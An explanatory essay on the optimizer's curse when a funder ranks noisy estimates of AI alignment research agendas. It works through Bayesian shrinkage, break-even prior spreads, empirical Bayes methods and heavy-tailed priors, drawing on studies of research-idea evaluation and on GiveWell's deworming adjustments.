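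Extra conceptual agendas can make a funder's final choice worse if the funder ranks by raw estimates. Ranking everything by corrected estimates prevents this, and the only downside of the extra agendas is then the work of assessing them. In titotal's simulation, the evaluator would have saved more lives by choosing from only the 15 grounded programs than by taking the highest estimate from all 30.

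Reusing old estimates can make the problem worse. Denrell and colleagues simulated 50 firms, each with high or low skill and a fixed amount of luck, and replaced the worst-performing tenth with newcomers in every period. A funder does something similar when it drops the weakest agendas from a standing list each year and adds new proposals. When luck was normally distributed, the share of highly skilled firms kept rising. When luck came from a distribution in which extreme values are fairly common, the share eventually fell back almost to its starting level of one half, as the list filled up with firms that had been extremely lucky in their single draw. When the simulation drew new luck for every firm in every period, the share kept rising under both distributions. A funder could do the equivalent by having new assessors estimate the surviving agendas each year without seeing the old figures.

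## Estimating how noisy each estimate is

In the funder's example, A loses first place to B once the noise in A's estimate exceeds about 12.9. To use that threshold, the funder has to estimate the noise, but assessors who estimate a benefit of 60 rarely say how far off they might be. Disagreement between assessors shows part of the noise, and the rest stays hidden at least until somebody does the research.

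### Risky outcomes and noisy estimates

Suppose everyone knows that an agenda has a 1-in-100 chance of producing a benefit of 5,000 and will otherwise produce nothing. Its true value is 50. The outcome is very uncertain, with a standard deviation of nearly 500, but the estimate of 50 has no noise. Its weight is therefore 1, and the funder should leave it at 50 even if comparable agendas average 20.

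Suppose the 1-in-100 is a guess. If such guesses are typically off by 0.2 percentage points, the noise is 0.002 × 5,000, or 10. With the usual prior (mean 20, spread 10), the corrected estimate is 35. If such guesses are typically off by 0.4 percentage points, the noise is 20 and the corrected estimate is 26.

A funder who mistook the spread of outcomes for noise would put 500 into the formula instead. The weight would be about 0.0004, and the estimate of 50 would fall to 20.01. Every long shot would end up close to the prior mean, however well people understood its chances.

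Long shots tend to have noisy estimates because a huge payoff multiplies any error in the probability. An agenda with a 1% chance of producing 5,000 units and one with a 50% chance of producing 100 both have an expected value of 50. An assessor would have to misjudge the second agenda's chances by 20 percentage points to be off by 20 units, but a mistake of 0.4 points produces the same error for the long shot.

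The funder should ask assessors how far they would expect their figure to move if they could study the agenda for another year, rather than how widely the results might vary. This is the better question because the true value is the figure they would reach with unlimited analysis.

### What disagreement reveals

When n assessors estimate the same agenda and the funder averages their figures, the variance of the error has two parts:

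σ² = (shared error)² + (single-assessor variance)/n

The single-assessor variance measures how much individual assessors scatter around whatever they would say on average. Only this part shrinks as the panel grows.

A funder who has the individual figures can easily measure their scatter. Suppose A's estimate of 60 is the average of 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80. The squared distances from 60 add up to 1,000, and dividing by four gives a variance of 250. The average of all five figures therefore has a variance of 250/5, or 50. Five figures are too few to measure scatter reliably, so it is safer to pool the scatter over all agendas of the same kind.

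Sometimes the funder knows only the correlation, r, between two assessors' estimates across a list of agendas. If their errors are independent, the two sets of estimates move together only because the agendas differ in true value, which contributes τ². Each set also varies because of its own assessor's errors. The correlation is therefore

r = τ²/(τ² + single-assessor variance)

Rearranging gives

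single-assessor variance = τ²(1 − r)/r

With a prior spread of 10 and a correlation of 0.3, the noise variance for one assessor is 100 × 0.7/0.3, or about 233. Averaging five assessors' scores reduces it to about 47, which gives a σ of about 7. If that were the only noise in A's estimate, A's corrected estimate would be 47, well above B's 35.

Suppose, though, that the assessors also misjudge conceptual agendas as a group, typically by 15. This adds 15², or 225, to the variance, raising it to about 272. Adding more assessors can reduce only the other 47.

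| Assessors | Variance from disagreement | Variance from shared error | Noise in A's estimate | A's corrected estimate (B's is 35) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 233 | 225 | 21.4 | 27 |
| 5 | 47 | 225 | 16.5 | 31 |
| 20 | 12 | 225 | 15.4 | 32 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 225 | 15.0 | 32 |

No panel of any size would put A back in first place. With five assessors, A falls behind B if the shared error exceeds about 11, and the funder cannot tell from the panel's figures whether it does.

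The calculation from r works if the shared error moves every conceptual agenda by the same unknown amount, because a constant shift doesn't affect a correlation. But the shared error may differ between agendas, for example if all five assessors have read the same persuasive essay about one of them. The assessors then agree partly because they make the same mistakes, and the formula understates how much their figures scatter. If the shared error varied across agendas with a standard deviation of 15, a correlation of 0.3 would imply a single-assessor variance of about 758 instead of 233, and the total error variance of the five-assessor average would be about 377. Measuring the scatter of the figures for each agenda directly avoids this problem.

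### Which shared errors matter

An error shared by all the estimates cancels completely only if all the agendas have the same weight. If A's weight is 0.2 and B's is 0.5, an error that raises every estimate by 15 adds 3 to A's corrected estimate and 7.5 to B's, which favors B, the agenda with the better evidence. If the estimates average well above the prior mean and a funder has no reason to think this list is unusually good, the funder can subtract the excess from every estimate before shrinking.

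An error that affects only conceptual agendas does more harm. For example, the assessors might all be too quick to assume that theorems about ideal agents will apply to real AI systems. If this error added 15 to A's estimate, A would have scored 45 without it, below B's 50. A funder choosing between two conceptual agendas could ignore the error, since it raises both estimates.

titotal warns that people who treat correlated errors as independent will overcorrect for the optimizer's curse. That is true of errors common to the whole list. Leaving out an error that affects only the conceptual agendas has the opposite result, because the funder then trusts the conceptual estimates too much.

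Measuring shared error requires comparing estimates with what the research turned out to be worth. titotal points out that the records needed for this exist mostly in fields where the uncertainty was low to begin with.

### When researchers carried out the ideas

One such comparison comes from research on prompting, or how to word instructions to language models. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas that experts had already scored as written proposals. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an AI agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, had written the other 24.

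The researchers chose topics they wanted to work on, and Si and colleagues randomly assigned each of them an idea from those topics. Each researcher spent an average of 103 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a short paper about the results. Reviewers who did not know which ideas came from the AI then scored the papers. The table gives the average scores on a scale of 1 to 10.

| Measure | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
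|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before anyone carried them out, and lower afterwards. With only 43 ideas, the human lead after execution could be chance. There is stronger evidence that the AI ideas' scores fell further, since they dropped significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every measure.

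Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that a method would work. One wrote that an AI idea would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, though its success was hard to predict. Afterward, almost every reviewer considered the results, and many noticed missing comparisons or weak experimental designs that reviewers had overlooked in the proposals. A larger panel reading the same proposals would probably have made the same assumption, so the error seems to be shared across reviewers.

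The AI ideas' overall score fell by about 2.0 on average, compared with 0.6 for the human ideas. The extra fall of about 1.3 suggests that reviewers overrated the AI ideas as a group, which is a bias rather than noise. Noise puts some estimates too high and others too low, so it produces an average fall only if someone has selected the ideas for their high scores, and Si and colleagues assigned them at random.

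Bias and noise need different corrections. If the funder knows that assessors overrate one kind of idea by 1.3 points, it can correct for this by subtracting 1.3. That takes the AI ideas from 5.4 to about 4.0, below the human ideas' 4.6, without any shrinkage. Shrinkage would be the wrong correction because it would raise the AI ideas that scored below the prior mean, even though reviewers had probably overrated those too. A bias is part of the shared error until someone measures it, after which only the remaining uncertainty about its size counts as noise.

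The correlation between the first and later scores within each group indicates how noisy the first scores were. For overall scores, it was 0.16 among the human ideas and −0.09 among the AI ideas. Ideas that scored well on paper later did hardly any better than others in their group, which suggests giving the first scores a weight close to zero.

With so few ideas, however, each of those correlations could be off by 0.4 or more in either direction, so they can't show that reviewers judged the AI ideas less reliably than the human ones. The later score also comes from a single attempt by one researcher, judged by four or five reviewers. Some of the mismatch is therefore luck in the attempt, which is risk in the outcome rather than error in the original estimate.

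### When safety researchers judge proposals

For alignment research, there is better evidence about how much evaluators disagree than about how accurate they are. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can judge safety research proposals by comparing their judgments with those of humans. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers independently scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

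Baig and colleagues found that before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of researchers outside their pair 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After the discussions, agreement was 49%. Among revised preferences held with strong confidence, it was 68%, though that figure comes from only 65 comparisons.

The headline figure for human agreement is higher, at 77%, but it applies to 92 pairs chosen for being clear, unlike a funder's close calls. In each pair, a researcher with strong confidence had scored the proposals at least two points apart on the five-point scale.

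You can estimate the correlation r between two assessors' scores from how often they put a pair in the same order. If the scores follow bell curves, the assessors agree on the order of a random pair with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, with the angle in radians. The table shows the noise implied by three rates of agreement, using the formula for single-assessor variance and a prior spread of 10.

| Agreement on pairs | Correlation between assessors | Noise for one assessor | Noise for the average of five |
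|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 0.09 | 31 | 14 |
| 60% | 0.30 | 15 | 7 |
| 68% | 0.54 | 9 | 4 |

The correlation of 0.3 in the earlier example therefore corresponds to agreement on about 60% of pairs. If agreement were 53%, disagreement alone would make A's estimate noisy enough to put B first, even with five assessors and no shared error. These figures are rough, and they describe short projects rather than whole agendas. A LessWrong commenter on *TASTE* estimated that the judges had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. A funder's panel could take longer and might agree more.

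Recordings of the discussions help explain the disagreement. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know about relevant earlier work. Careful assessors can avoid most such mistakes. Another 23% of cases came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations.

A further 21% arose because the researchers gave different weights to importance, tractability and novelty. People who value different things can disagree about a proposal without anyone making an error. The funder can reduce this part by telling the assessors exactly which quantity to estimate.

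Discussion also makes noise harder to measure, because two people who have talked a proposal over no longer make independent errors. Baig and colleagues therefore checked each researcher against the pair that had held a separate conversation. If a funder's panel meets before anyone writes down a figure, its members will agree more closely than their knowledge justifies. Collecting figures before the meeting lets the funder measure the scatter without this distortion, and the panel can still revise them afterward.

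AI assessors would enlarge a panel cheaply, but the best model in the test, Claude Fable 5, matched the human preferences on only 60% of the selected pairs. The models also tended to overrate proposals that closely answered the question in the prompt. Adding more models with the same bias would not average it out.

### Are conceptual agendas harder to judge?

There seems to be no direct evidence that assessors judge conceptual agendas less reliably than empirical ones. Every proposal in TASTE and every idea that Si and colleagues tested was empirical. titotal expects the optimizer's curse to be worse for causes without experimental data, but offers no measurements.

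The expectation is reasonable. When an experiment fails, all the assessors learn at once that they were too optimistic, but a false assumption in a theoretical argument can survive for years because everyone in the field shares it. This is a stronger reason to expect more shared error in conceptual estimates than to expect more disagreement. Researchers who judged empirical proposals independently already agreed so rarely that agreement on conceptual proposals could hardly be much lower.

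A funder could test whether assessors disagree more about conceptual agendas than empirical ones by having one panel score a mixed list and comparing the correlation between assessors' scores for each kind. If the true correlations were 0.5 for empirical agendas and 0.3 for conceptual ones, and five assessors scored every agenda, the funder would need roughly 90 agendas of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The test would also miss any errors that the assessors share.

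Baig and colleagues mention a separate dataset of conceptual arguments rated by experts. Comparing its rater agreement with that in TASTE would be a start, although an argument is much smaller than an agenda.

Until someone does this work, any claim that conceptual estimates are, say, twice as noisy is a judgment, and a funder who relies on it should say so. It also helps to state the value at which the order changes. When B's noise is 10 and five assessors of A have a correlation of 0.3, the order changes if the whole panel could be wrong about A by more than about 11. That seems like a small error for a speculative agenda that they put at 60, but others may reasonably disagree.

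### Correcting twice

Before shrinking an estimate, the funder needs to check whether someone has already shrunk it. GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, has done this for deworming, which means giving children drugs that kill parasitic worms. According to GiveWell's *Combination Deworming* (2013), the evidence that deworming raises children's incomes as adults comes mainly from one trial in Kenya and its follow-ups. GiveWell multiplies the trial's effect by 0.13, which it calls a replicability adjustment.

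The adjustment is a form of shrinkage. GiveWell initially expected deworming to raise income by about 1%. The follow-ups estimated about 11%, and multiplying that by 0.13 gives about 1.4%. The 0.13 is the ratio of the corrected effect to the original one, not the weight w. The weight is the share of the distance from 1% to 11% that remains after the correction, about 0.04. Using 0.13 as the weight in the formula would give 2.3%.

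titotal argues that adding a further adjustment for the optimizer's curse would be a mistake, since the 0.13 already allows for lucky trial results. Multiplying by 0.13 again would leave an effect of about 0.2%. That is far below the 1% that GiveWell expected without the trial, so a favorable result would have counted as evidence against deworming.

The factor appears to be current. GiveWell wrote in December 2024 that its staff were not working on improving its assessment of the deworming evidence. GiveWell's *Lookback* (2025), a review of its deworming grants in India published in January 2026, did not revisit the assumed effect on lifetime income.

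GiveWell applies the same 0.13 multiplier to every deworming program, which can move them all below other kinds of charity but cannot change their order relative to one another. A separate adjustment lowers the estimates because children in the Kenyan trial had far heavier infections than children in today's programs, partly due to an El Niño event. This adjustment corrects a known bias in applying the trial elsewhere, so using both does not count the same problem twice.

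titotal also suspects that GiveWell still favors uncertain programs, because it adjusts each program in isolation and ignores the later selection among them. If every program received the right amount of shrinkage, that would be harmless, since the winner needs the same weight as any other option. The danger is an uneven adjustment, where deworming gets a heavy discount for weak evidence and another program with equally weak evidence gets none.

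Alignment assessors may apply such discounts without mentioning them. Suppose the arguments for A suggest a benefit of 110, but the assessors know that such figures rarely hold up and report 38. If the noise is 20, 38 is already the corrected estimate, and it is higher than B's 35. A funder who mistakes 38 for a raw figure and shrinks it again gets about 24 and wrongly ranks B first.

The simplest safeguard is to ask the assessors whether their estimates already allow for error. If it is too late to ask, the spread of the estimates can help indicate whether they do. With a prior spread of 10, raw conceptual estimates with a noise of 20 should have a standard deviation of about 22 across agendas, compared with 14 for empirical estimates with a noise of 10. Correction reduces these to about 4.5 and 7. If the conceptual estimates on a long list vary less than the empirical ones, the assessors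 have probably discounted them already.

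## Choosing what each estimate is pulled toward

B ranks first, by 35 to 28, under the funder's usual prior (mean 20, spread 10) with a noise of 20 for A and 10 for B. That prior treats conceptual and empirical agendas as one population. If the funder uses a separate prior for conceptual agendas, A can stay first with the same estimate and noise.

### The break-even spread

Noise matters only relative to the spread of true values, since the weight can also be written as 1/(1 + (σ/τ)²).

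Suppose the true values of conceptual agendas have a spread of 20 instead of 10, while their mean stays at 20 and B's prior is unchanged. A's weight rises from 0.2 to 400/(400 + 400), or 0.5, and its corrected estimate rises from 28 to 40. B's corrected estimate is still 35, so A ranks first.

A ties with B when A keeps 15 of the 40 points by which its estimate exceeds the prior mean, which requires a weight of 0.375. Solving τ²/(τ² + 400) = 0.375 gives τ² = 240, or a spread of about 15.5.

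A standard deviation is hard to judge directly, so the funder can instead estimate how common very good agendas are. With a standard deviation of 10, about 2% of agendas are worth 40 or more, which is twice the mean of 20. With a standard deviation of 15.5, about 10% are. So with a mean of 20, A should stay first if more than about 10% of conceptual agendas are worth at least twice the mean.

A ranks first only if conceptual agendas have a wider spread than the other kind. If both kinds have a spread of 20, A still corrects to 40, but B corrects to 44 and ranks first.

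Someone can therefore accept the formula but reject the reversal. A researcher might think that nine in ten conceptual agendas are worth nothing and that the tenth is worth 100, because it solves a problem that experiments never would. Conceptual agendas would then have a mean of 10, half that of the empirical ones, and a spread of 30. The formula would give A a weight of 900/1,300, or about 0.69, and a corrected estimate of about 45. (The exact figure for such a lopsided prior is about 58.) This researcher has a lower opinion of conceptual work in general than the funder does, but would still fund A, because the few good agendas are so much better than the rest that a high estimate is a strong sign that A is one of them.

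### One prior or two

A funder who knows the noise variance can work out a prior from a long enough list of estimates, a method statisticians call empirical Bayes. If the errors average out to zero, the average estimate is a fair guess at the prior mean. The variance of the estimates is τ² + σ², so subtracting the noise variance σ² leaves the prior variance τ².

The argument for a common prior is that estimating a separate spread for each type of agenda takes a lot of estimates. Suppose the list has 15 conceptual agendas whose true values have a spread of 10. Their estimates should have a variance of 500, but the variance in a sample of 15 is typically off by about 190. In about a third of such samples it falls below 400, so subtracting the noise variance gives a negative τ². In about a fifth, it implies a spread above 15.5, which would wrongly keep A first. If the true spread is 20, the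 estimated spread falls below 15.5 about a third of the time. The funder would need roughly 70 conceptual agendas to have an 80% chance of telling a spread of 20 from one of 10.

If both kinds of agenda share a prior, adding 15 empirical agendas reduces the typical error in τ² from about 190 to about 70, because the empirical estimates are less noisy.

Most of what the funder learns this way is about empirical agendas, though. Analysts often weight each estimate by 1/σ² when they calculate the prior mean, which gives empirical agendas 80% of the weight if there are equal numbers of empirical and conceptual ones. If the true averages are 30 for conceptual agendas and 20 for empirical ones, the common mean is 22. With the prior's spread still at 10, A corrects to about 30 and B to 36. With the right mean for each kind, A would correct to 36 and B to 35, so the reversal comes from using a common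 mean.

A hierarchical prior is a compromise between the two. It treats the mean for each kind of agenda as uncertain and shrinks it toward an overall mean, as the ordinary correction shrinks each agenda's estimate. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* suggests using Smith and Winkler's version when the funder's prior may be wrong.

Suppose the 15 conceptual estimates average 30. The standard error of that average is about 5.8. If the funder expects the mean for a kind of agenda to differ by about 5 from an overall mean of 20, the conceptual mean gets a weight of 0.43 and moves from 30 to about 24. A's corrected estimate is then about 31, still behind B's. But the figure of 5 is a guess, and a list with only two kinds of agenda provides almost no evidence about how much kinds differ.

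### When noise predicts true value

The usual way of pooling assumes that an estimate's noise level does not help predict the true value. In *Empirical Bayes When Estimation Precision Predicts Parameters* (2024; later published in *Econometrica*, 2026), the Stanford economist Jiafeng Chen calls this assumption precision independence, tests it on data about American neighborhoods, and proposes a method for cases where it fails.

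The data come from the Opportunity Atlas, which estimates how children from low-income families in each census tract fare as adults. A program in the Seattle area, Creating Moves to Opportunity, shrank such estimates and helped low-income families move to tracts in the top third. Like the funder, the program had to choose from a list of noisy estimates.

One measure in the atlas is the chance that a Black child whose parents are at the 25th percentile of income will reach the top fifth. Tracts with many low-income Black households have large samples, so their estimates are precise. These tracts also tend to be poorer and offer worse prospects. The noisiest estimates therefore tend to come from the better tracts, and shrinking every tract's estimate toward one mean pulls those noisy estimates down too far.

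Chen gives the example of two tracts, one in Englewood, New Jersey, and the other in East Richmond, California. The Richmond tract's raw estimate is about 5 percentage points higher. Tracts with noise levels similar to Richmond's also average about 5 points higher than tracts with noise levels similar to Englewood's. The standard correction still ranks Englewood first, because it pulls Richmond's noisier estimate toward a mean that is too low for tracts with that much noise.

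Chen's method, CLOSE, first estimates how the mean and standard deviation of the true values change with the noise. At each noise level, the mean is the average estimate, and the variance of the true values is the variance of the estimates minus the noise variance. Chen then subtracts from each estimate the mean for its noise level and divides the result by the standard deviation of the true values at that level. This puts all the tracts on one scale, so he can pool them to estimate the shape of the prior, which he assumes is the same at every noise level. Finally, he uses this prior to calculate corrected estimates and ranks the tracts by them.

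If that shape is a bell curve, the result is the usual formula, m + w(x − m), except that m and τ now depend on the noise. Chen notes that even when it isn't, no other linear function of the estimate has a smaller average squared error.

He first compared methods on simulated data that resembled the atlas, using 15 measures of how children fare. For each method, the table gives the median share of the possible improvement over raw estimates that it achieved. A method would score 100% if it did as well as someone who knew the true prior. The last column shows results when the methods could also use facts about each tract, such as its poverty rate.

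| Method | Without facts about the tract | With facts about the tract |
|---|---|---|
| One bell-curve prior for all tracts | 31% | 72% |
| One prior of any shape for all tracts | 50% | 81% |
| Mean and spread follow a simple trend with noise, bell curve | 74% | 89% |
| Mean and spread vary freely with noise, any shape | 86% | 95% |

Letting the prior's mean and spread depend on each estimate's noise helped more than refining the shape of a shared prior. On one measure, the shared bell-curve prior did much worse than no shrinkage. Chen attributes such failures partly to weighting by precision, which lets the tracts with the most precise estimates determine the prior mean.

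He then used the real estimates to select the top third of tracts in each of the 20 largest commuting zones. To check the selections, he split each estimate into two parts with independent errors, chose tracts using one part and scored them on the other. Standard shrinkage selected worse tracts than the raw estimates did on 4 of the 15 measures even when it used the facts about each tract, and on nearly all 15 when it didn't. On the median measure, switching from standard shrinkage to CLOSE gained 2.6 times as much as switching from raw estimates to standard shrinkage.

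So correcting with a wrongly pooled prior can be worse than not correcting, but it isn't always. On the measure the Seattle program used, noise predicted true value only weakly, and standard shrinkage still selected better tracts than the raw estimates did.

### A few dozen agendas instead of thousands of tracts

Chen's warning about pooling applies to research agendas, and so does his formula with a separate mean and spread for each kind. If the kind with noisier estimates is better on average, or varies more in quality, using a common prior will rank the best agendas of that kind too low.

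His way of finding the mean and spread is much harder to apply, because a funder with a few dozen agendas has too few to estimate how true values change with noise. The funder could at most estimate one mean and one spread for each kind of agenda, which is about as detailed as the simple trend in the table. That trend achieved most of the possible gain for neighborhoods, but it was based on far more data.

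The noise is a bigger problem because the funder has to guess it, whereas Chen knows it from the size of each sample. The guess affects τ as well as σ. If the raw conceptual estimates have a variance of 800 and the noise is 20, the true values have a spread of 20 and A corrects to 40. If the noise is 25 instead, the spread is only about 13 and A corrects to about 29. The tie comes at a noise of about 22.4, and nobody can estimate the noise in an agenda's assessment that precisely.

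Chen also assumes that the errors average zero at every noise level. If assessors overrate conceptual agendas by 10 on average, a prior based on those estimates will have a mean of 30 instead of 20. A's corrected estimate is then 36, which ranks it first, although removing the bias before shrinking would give 26. A common prior gives some protection against this bias because only part of a high conceptual average counts as merit.

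It isn't clear whether agendas with noisier estimates would tend to be more or less valuable. Researchers may keep studying the agendas that do well, in which case the less noisy ones would tend to be more valuable. Or the best remaining opportunities may be in young agendas that few people have examined, so that noise would go with high value, as it did in the neighborhoods. There is almost no track record to check, so a funder who uses separate priors is mostly relying on judgment.

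### Christian Smith's objection

Christian Smith (2019) criticizes that reliance on judgment in *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*. He had been an analyst at GiveWell for about two and a half years, mostly as the person responsible for its main cost-effectiveness analyses. He grants that the Bayesian correction may be excellent for an organization with plenty of past estimates and precise measurements of how the same activities turned out. But he calls it "unworkable" in most of the cases that concern effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with limited resources, because those records don't exist.

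Christian Smith also rejects two common substitutes. The first is to treat every possibility as equally likely, but he replies that "a state of ignorance is not a probability distribution". The second comes from GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky, who preferred to use intuition as his prior and thought a formal calculation was rarely reasonable. Smith finds this odd, because anyone who can describe a prior can calculate with it. He suspects that Karnofsky's intuitions are not really priors, and that Karnofsky is recommending ordinary critical thinking under a mathematical name.

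The writer David Chapman coined the phrase "wrong-way reduction" for replacing a hard problem with a simple procedure that turns out to be more troublesome, often because it needs something nobody has. To show how unstable guessed figures are, Christian Smith tries to estimate the chance that someone will develop whole-brain emulation (running a copy of a brain on a computer) in his lifetime. He starts with 1 in 10,000, changes his mind to 1 in 100 and compromises on 1 in 1,000.

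A funder who has to choose a number for the spread of conceptual agendas could easily do the same, considering 10, then 20, and settling on 15. At 15, A's corrected estimate is 34.4 and B ranks first by 0.6. At 16, A ranks first by about the same margin. Nothing the funder knows about conceptual research could justify choosing 15 over 16.

Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum disagreed about how much this matters. One replied that a funder can always specify a prior, and that any particular prior is as hard to attack as to defend. If several priors seem reasonable, the funder should average over them.

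Suppose the funder in the example thinks conceptual spreads of 10 and 20 are equally likely. An estimate as high as A's 60 is somewhat more likely under the wider spread, so it raises the probability of that spread to 59%. Averaging A's corrected estimates of 28 and 40 with those probabilities gives 35.1, against B's 35.0. If the funder had started at 60% for the narrower spread, B would lead by about 1, and if they had started at 60% for the wider one, A would lead by about 1. Averaging gives a definite answer, but the funder now has to guess the odds on each spread, and the ranking is just as sensitive to that guess.

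Another reader used coins to show how much harm a wrong prior can do. In a version with invented numbers, you want the coin that lands heads most often, and you know that one coin lands heads 70% of the time. The other 30 are fair, but you don't know that and consider every bias equally likely. You flip each of the 30 three times. Any coin that lands heads all three times gets a corrected estimate of 80%, which beats the known coin. You would choose the best coin only if none of the 30 did this, which has about a 2% chance, so you would do better picking a coin at random.

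The first reader answered that this shows only that people with wrong beliefs make mistakes, whatever method they use. That seems right, but the example also shows that a wrong prior does more damage when the list is longer. With only one unknown coin, the same prior would lead you to the best coin seven times out of eight.

The first reader also asked how anyone could adjust for the curse without using probabilities. Christian Smith said he had no complete solution. He recommended favoring options that look good under several models, being skeptical of options that look good under only one, and learning more. The reader replied that this is good advice for judging any project, including one picked at random, and so is not a remedy for the curse in particular.

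Christian Smith acknowledged on the forum that effective altruists had rarely been able to check afterward whether their most uncertain priorities were worthwhile. He said mass deworming was likely a mistake in places where nearly all infections are light. GiveWell's staff told a reader that they had looked for an explicit adjustment for the curse and had not found a promising one.

The objection shows that B's lead of 35 to 28 shouldn't be presented as a finding, but it doesn't justify going back to the raw ranking, and Christian Smith doesn't recommend that either. Ranking by raw estimates gives every agenda a weight of 1, as if true values had an unlimited spread. A funder who accepts B's corrected estimate of 35 but puts A first is acting as if conceptual agendas had a spread above 15.5 or a mean above 20, even if the funder never states a prior.

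### Reporting the boundary

Instead of defending one prior, the funder can report which priors put each agenda first. Setting A's corrected estimate equal to B's and solving for the spread of conceptual agendas gives

break-even spread = σ_A × √((B's corrected estimate − A's prior mean)/(A's estimate − B's corrected estimate))

In the example this is 20 × √((35 − m)/25), or 4√(35 − m), where m is the prior mean for conceptual agendas. A ranks first if the spread is above this figure, and B if it is below. The table keeps B's prior at a mean of 20 and a spread of 10.

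| Mean for conceptual agendas | Break-even spread | Share of conceptual agendas worth 40 or more at that spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.7 | 5% |
| 10 | 20.0 | 7% |
| 20 | 15.5 | 10% |
| 25 | 12.6 | 12% |
| 30 | 8.9 | 13% |

If the mean is 35 or more, A ranks first whatever the spread. The researcher who thinks one conceptual agenda in ten is worth 100 has a mean of 10 and a spread of 30, which is well within the range where A ranks first. Someone with the same mean who thinks conceptual agendas vary no more than empirical ones would use a spread of 10. That is well within the range where B ranks first, and it corrects A's estimate to 20.

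The last column changes less than the others, so it may be the easiest to argue about. Only about 2% of the empirical agendas are worth 40 or more. To keep A first, someone who uses any of these means has to believe that agendas worth that much are at least twice as common among conceptual agendas, and usually several times as common.

The boundary also depends on guesses about A's noise and about B. When the conceptual mean is 20, the break-even spread is always about 77% of A's noise, so it would be 11.6 if the noise were 15 and 23.2 if it were 30. If the spread for empirical agendas were 8 instead of 10, B's corrected estimate would fall to about 32 and the break-even spread to about 12.9. If the empirical spread were 12, those figures would rise to about 38 and 17.8.

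A funder who publishes the ranking could add a sentence like this: "B ranks first unless more than about one conceptual agenda in ten is worth at least twice the average, assuming both kinds have the same average and A's estimate has a noise of 20." A specialist in conceptual work can dispute that sentence without redoing the calculation. There would be little to dispute if A's noise were 40, because the break-even spread would be 31 and A would stay first only if more than a quarter of conceptual agendas were worth at least twice the average.

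## How long tails weaken the correction

The break-even spread is calculated for true values that follow a bell curve, which makes outstanding agendas extremely rare. With a mean of 20 and a spread of 10, practically no agenda is worth 100 or more. A prior with a much longer upper tail can have a median of 20 and put one agenda in ten above 100. The tail makes little difference to an agenda estimated at 25, but it largely determines what the funder should believe about one estimated at 600.

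### How steeply the prior falls

Kenney, He and Gu (2018), in *Prior Distributions for Ranking Problems*, derive a formula that shows what the tail does. Write π(v) for the density of the prior at a true value v, which measures how common agendas of that value are. If an estimate x has little noise, the true value is probably close to x, so only the part of the prior near x matters. Over a short range, the prior is close to a straight line:

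π(v) ≈ π(x) + π′(x)(v − x)

Here π′(x) is the slope of the prior at x. The corrected estimate is x plus the average of v − x, with each v weighted by its prior density and by the bell curve of the error. That bell curve is symmetric around x, so v − x averages zero over it and (v − x)² averages σ². The weighted total of v − x is therefore σ²π′(x), and the total weight is π(x). Dividing one by the other gives

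corrected estimate ≈ x + σ²π′(x)/π(x)

Above the prior's peak the slope is negative, so the correction lowers the estimate. Kenney and colleagues write λ(x) for −π′(x)/π(x), the rate at which agendas become rarer as their value rises. If λ is 0.05, each extra unit of value makes agendas about 5% rarer. The penalty for noise is λ(x)σ², and it depends on the shape of the tail:

- Under a normal prior, λ(x) is (x − m)/τ², so the penalty grows with the estimate.
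- Under an exponential prior, λ is constant, and so is the penalty, λσ².
- Under a power law, with density proportional to x^−α, λ(x) is α/x. The penalty is ασ²/x, which fades as the estimate rises.

The approximation is accurate only when the noise is small compared with the distance over which the prior changes. In the funder's example with the normal prior, the noise is too large, at 20, or twice the prior's spread. The approximation would correct A's estimate of 60 to −100, but the exact answer is 28.

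### The same comparison at two scales

Suppose the assessors had put A at 600 and B at 500 instead of 60 and 50, with the noise still 20 for A and 10 for B. The table uses the exact formulas for the normal and exponential priors and the approximation for the power law. The exponential prior has λ = 0.05. The power law has α = 2, so doubling the value an agenda must reach halves the number of agendas that reach it.

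| Prior | A at 60 | B at 50 | A at 600 | B at 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean 20, spread 10 | 28 | 35 | 136 | 260 |
| Exponential, λ = 0.05 | 40 | 45 | 580 | 495 |
| Power law, α = 2 | 47 | 46 | 599 | 500 |

Under the normal prior, B ranks first at both scales. Its lead grows from 7 to 124 because the correction removes 80% of A's distance from the prior mean, however large that distance is. Under the exponential prior, A needs a lead of λ(σ_A² − σ_B²), or 15 units, to stay first. Its lead is 10 at the smaller scale and 100 at the larger one, so it stays first only at the larger scale. Under the power law, the correction subtracts about 1 unit from the estimate of 600 and almost nothing from the estimate of 500, so A stays first there too.

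The near-tie in the last row is approximate, because A's estimate of 60 is only three times its noise. If the power law starts at 10, which gives it a median of 20, an exact calculation gives corrected values of about 42 for A and 45 for B. If it starts at 5, A drops to about 38 and B stays at about 45. With an estimate of 60, A could still be an ordinary agenda with a lucky estimate, so its corrected value depends on how common ordinary agendas are. When the estimates are 120 for A and 100 for B, A leads by about 113 to 98 after correction.

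A funder who received an estimate of 600 should not believe the figure of 136 either. Under the normal prior, conceptual estimates have a standard deviation of about 22, so 600 is 26 standard deviations above the mean, which is a good reason to think the prior or the assumed noise is wrong.

### What the wrong tail costs

Kenney and colleagues also work out how much value a selector loses by ranking with the wrong prior. For two agendas drawn at random, the expected loss, beyond what the right prior would give, is approximately

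½(σ_A² − σ_B²)² × ∫π(x)²(λ(x) − λ̂(x))² dx

where λ belongs to the true prior and λ̂ to the one the funder uses. The loss is zero if the noise is equal, as it should be, since the order then stands under any shared prior.

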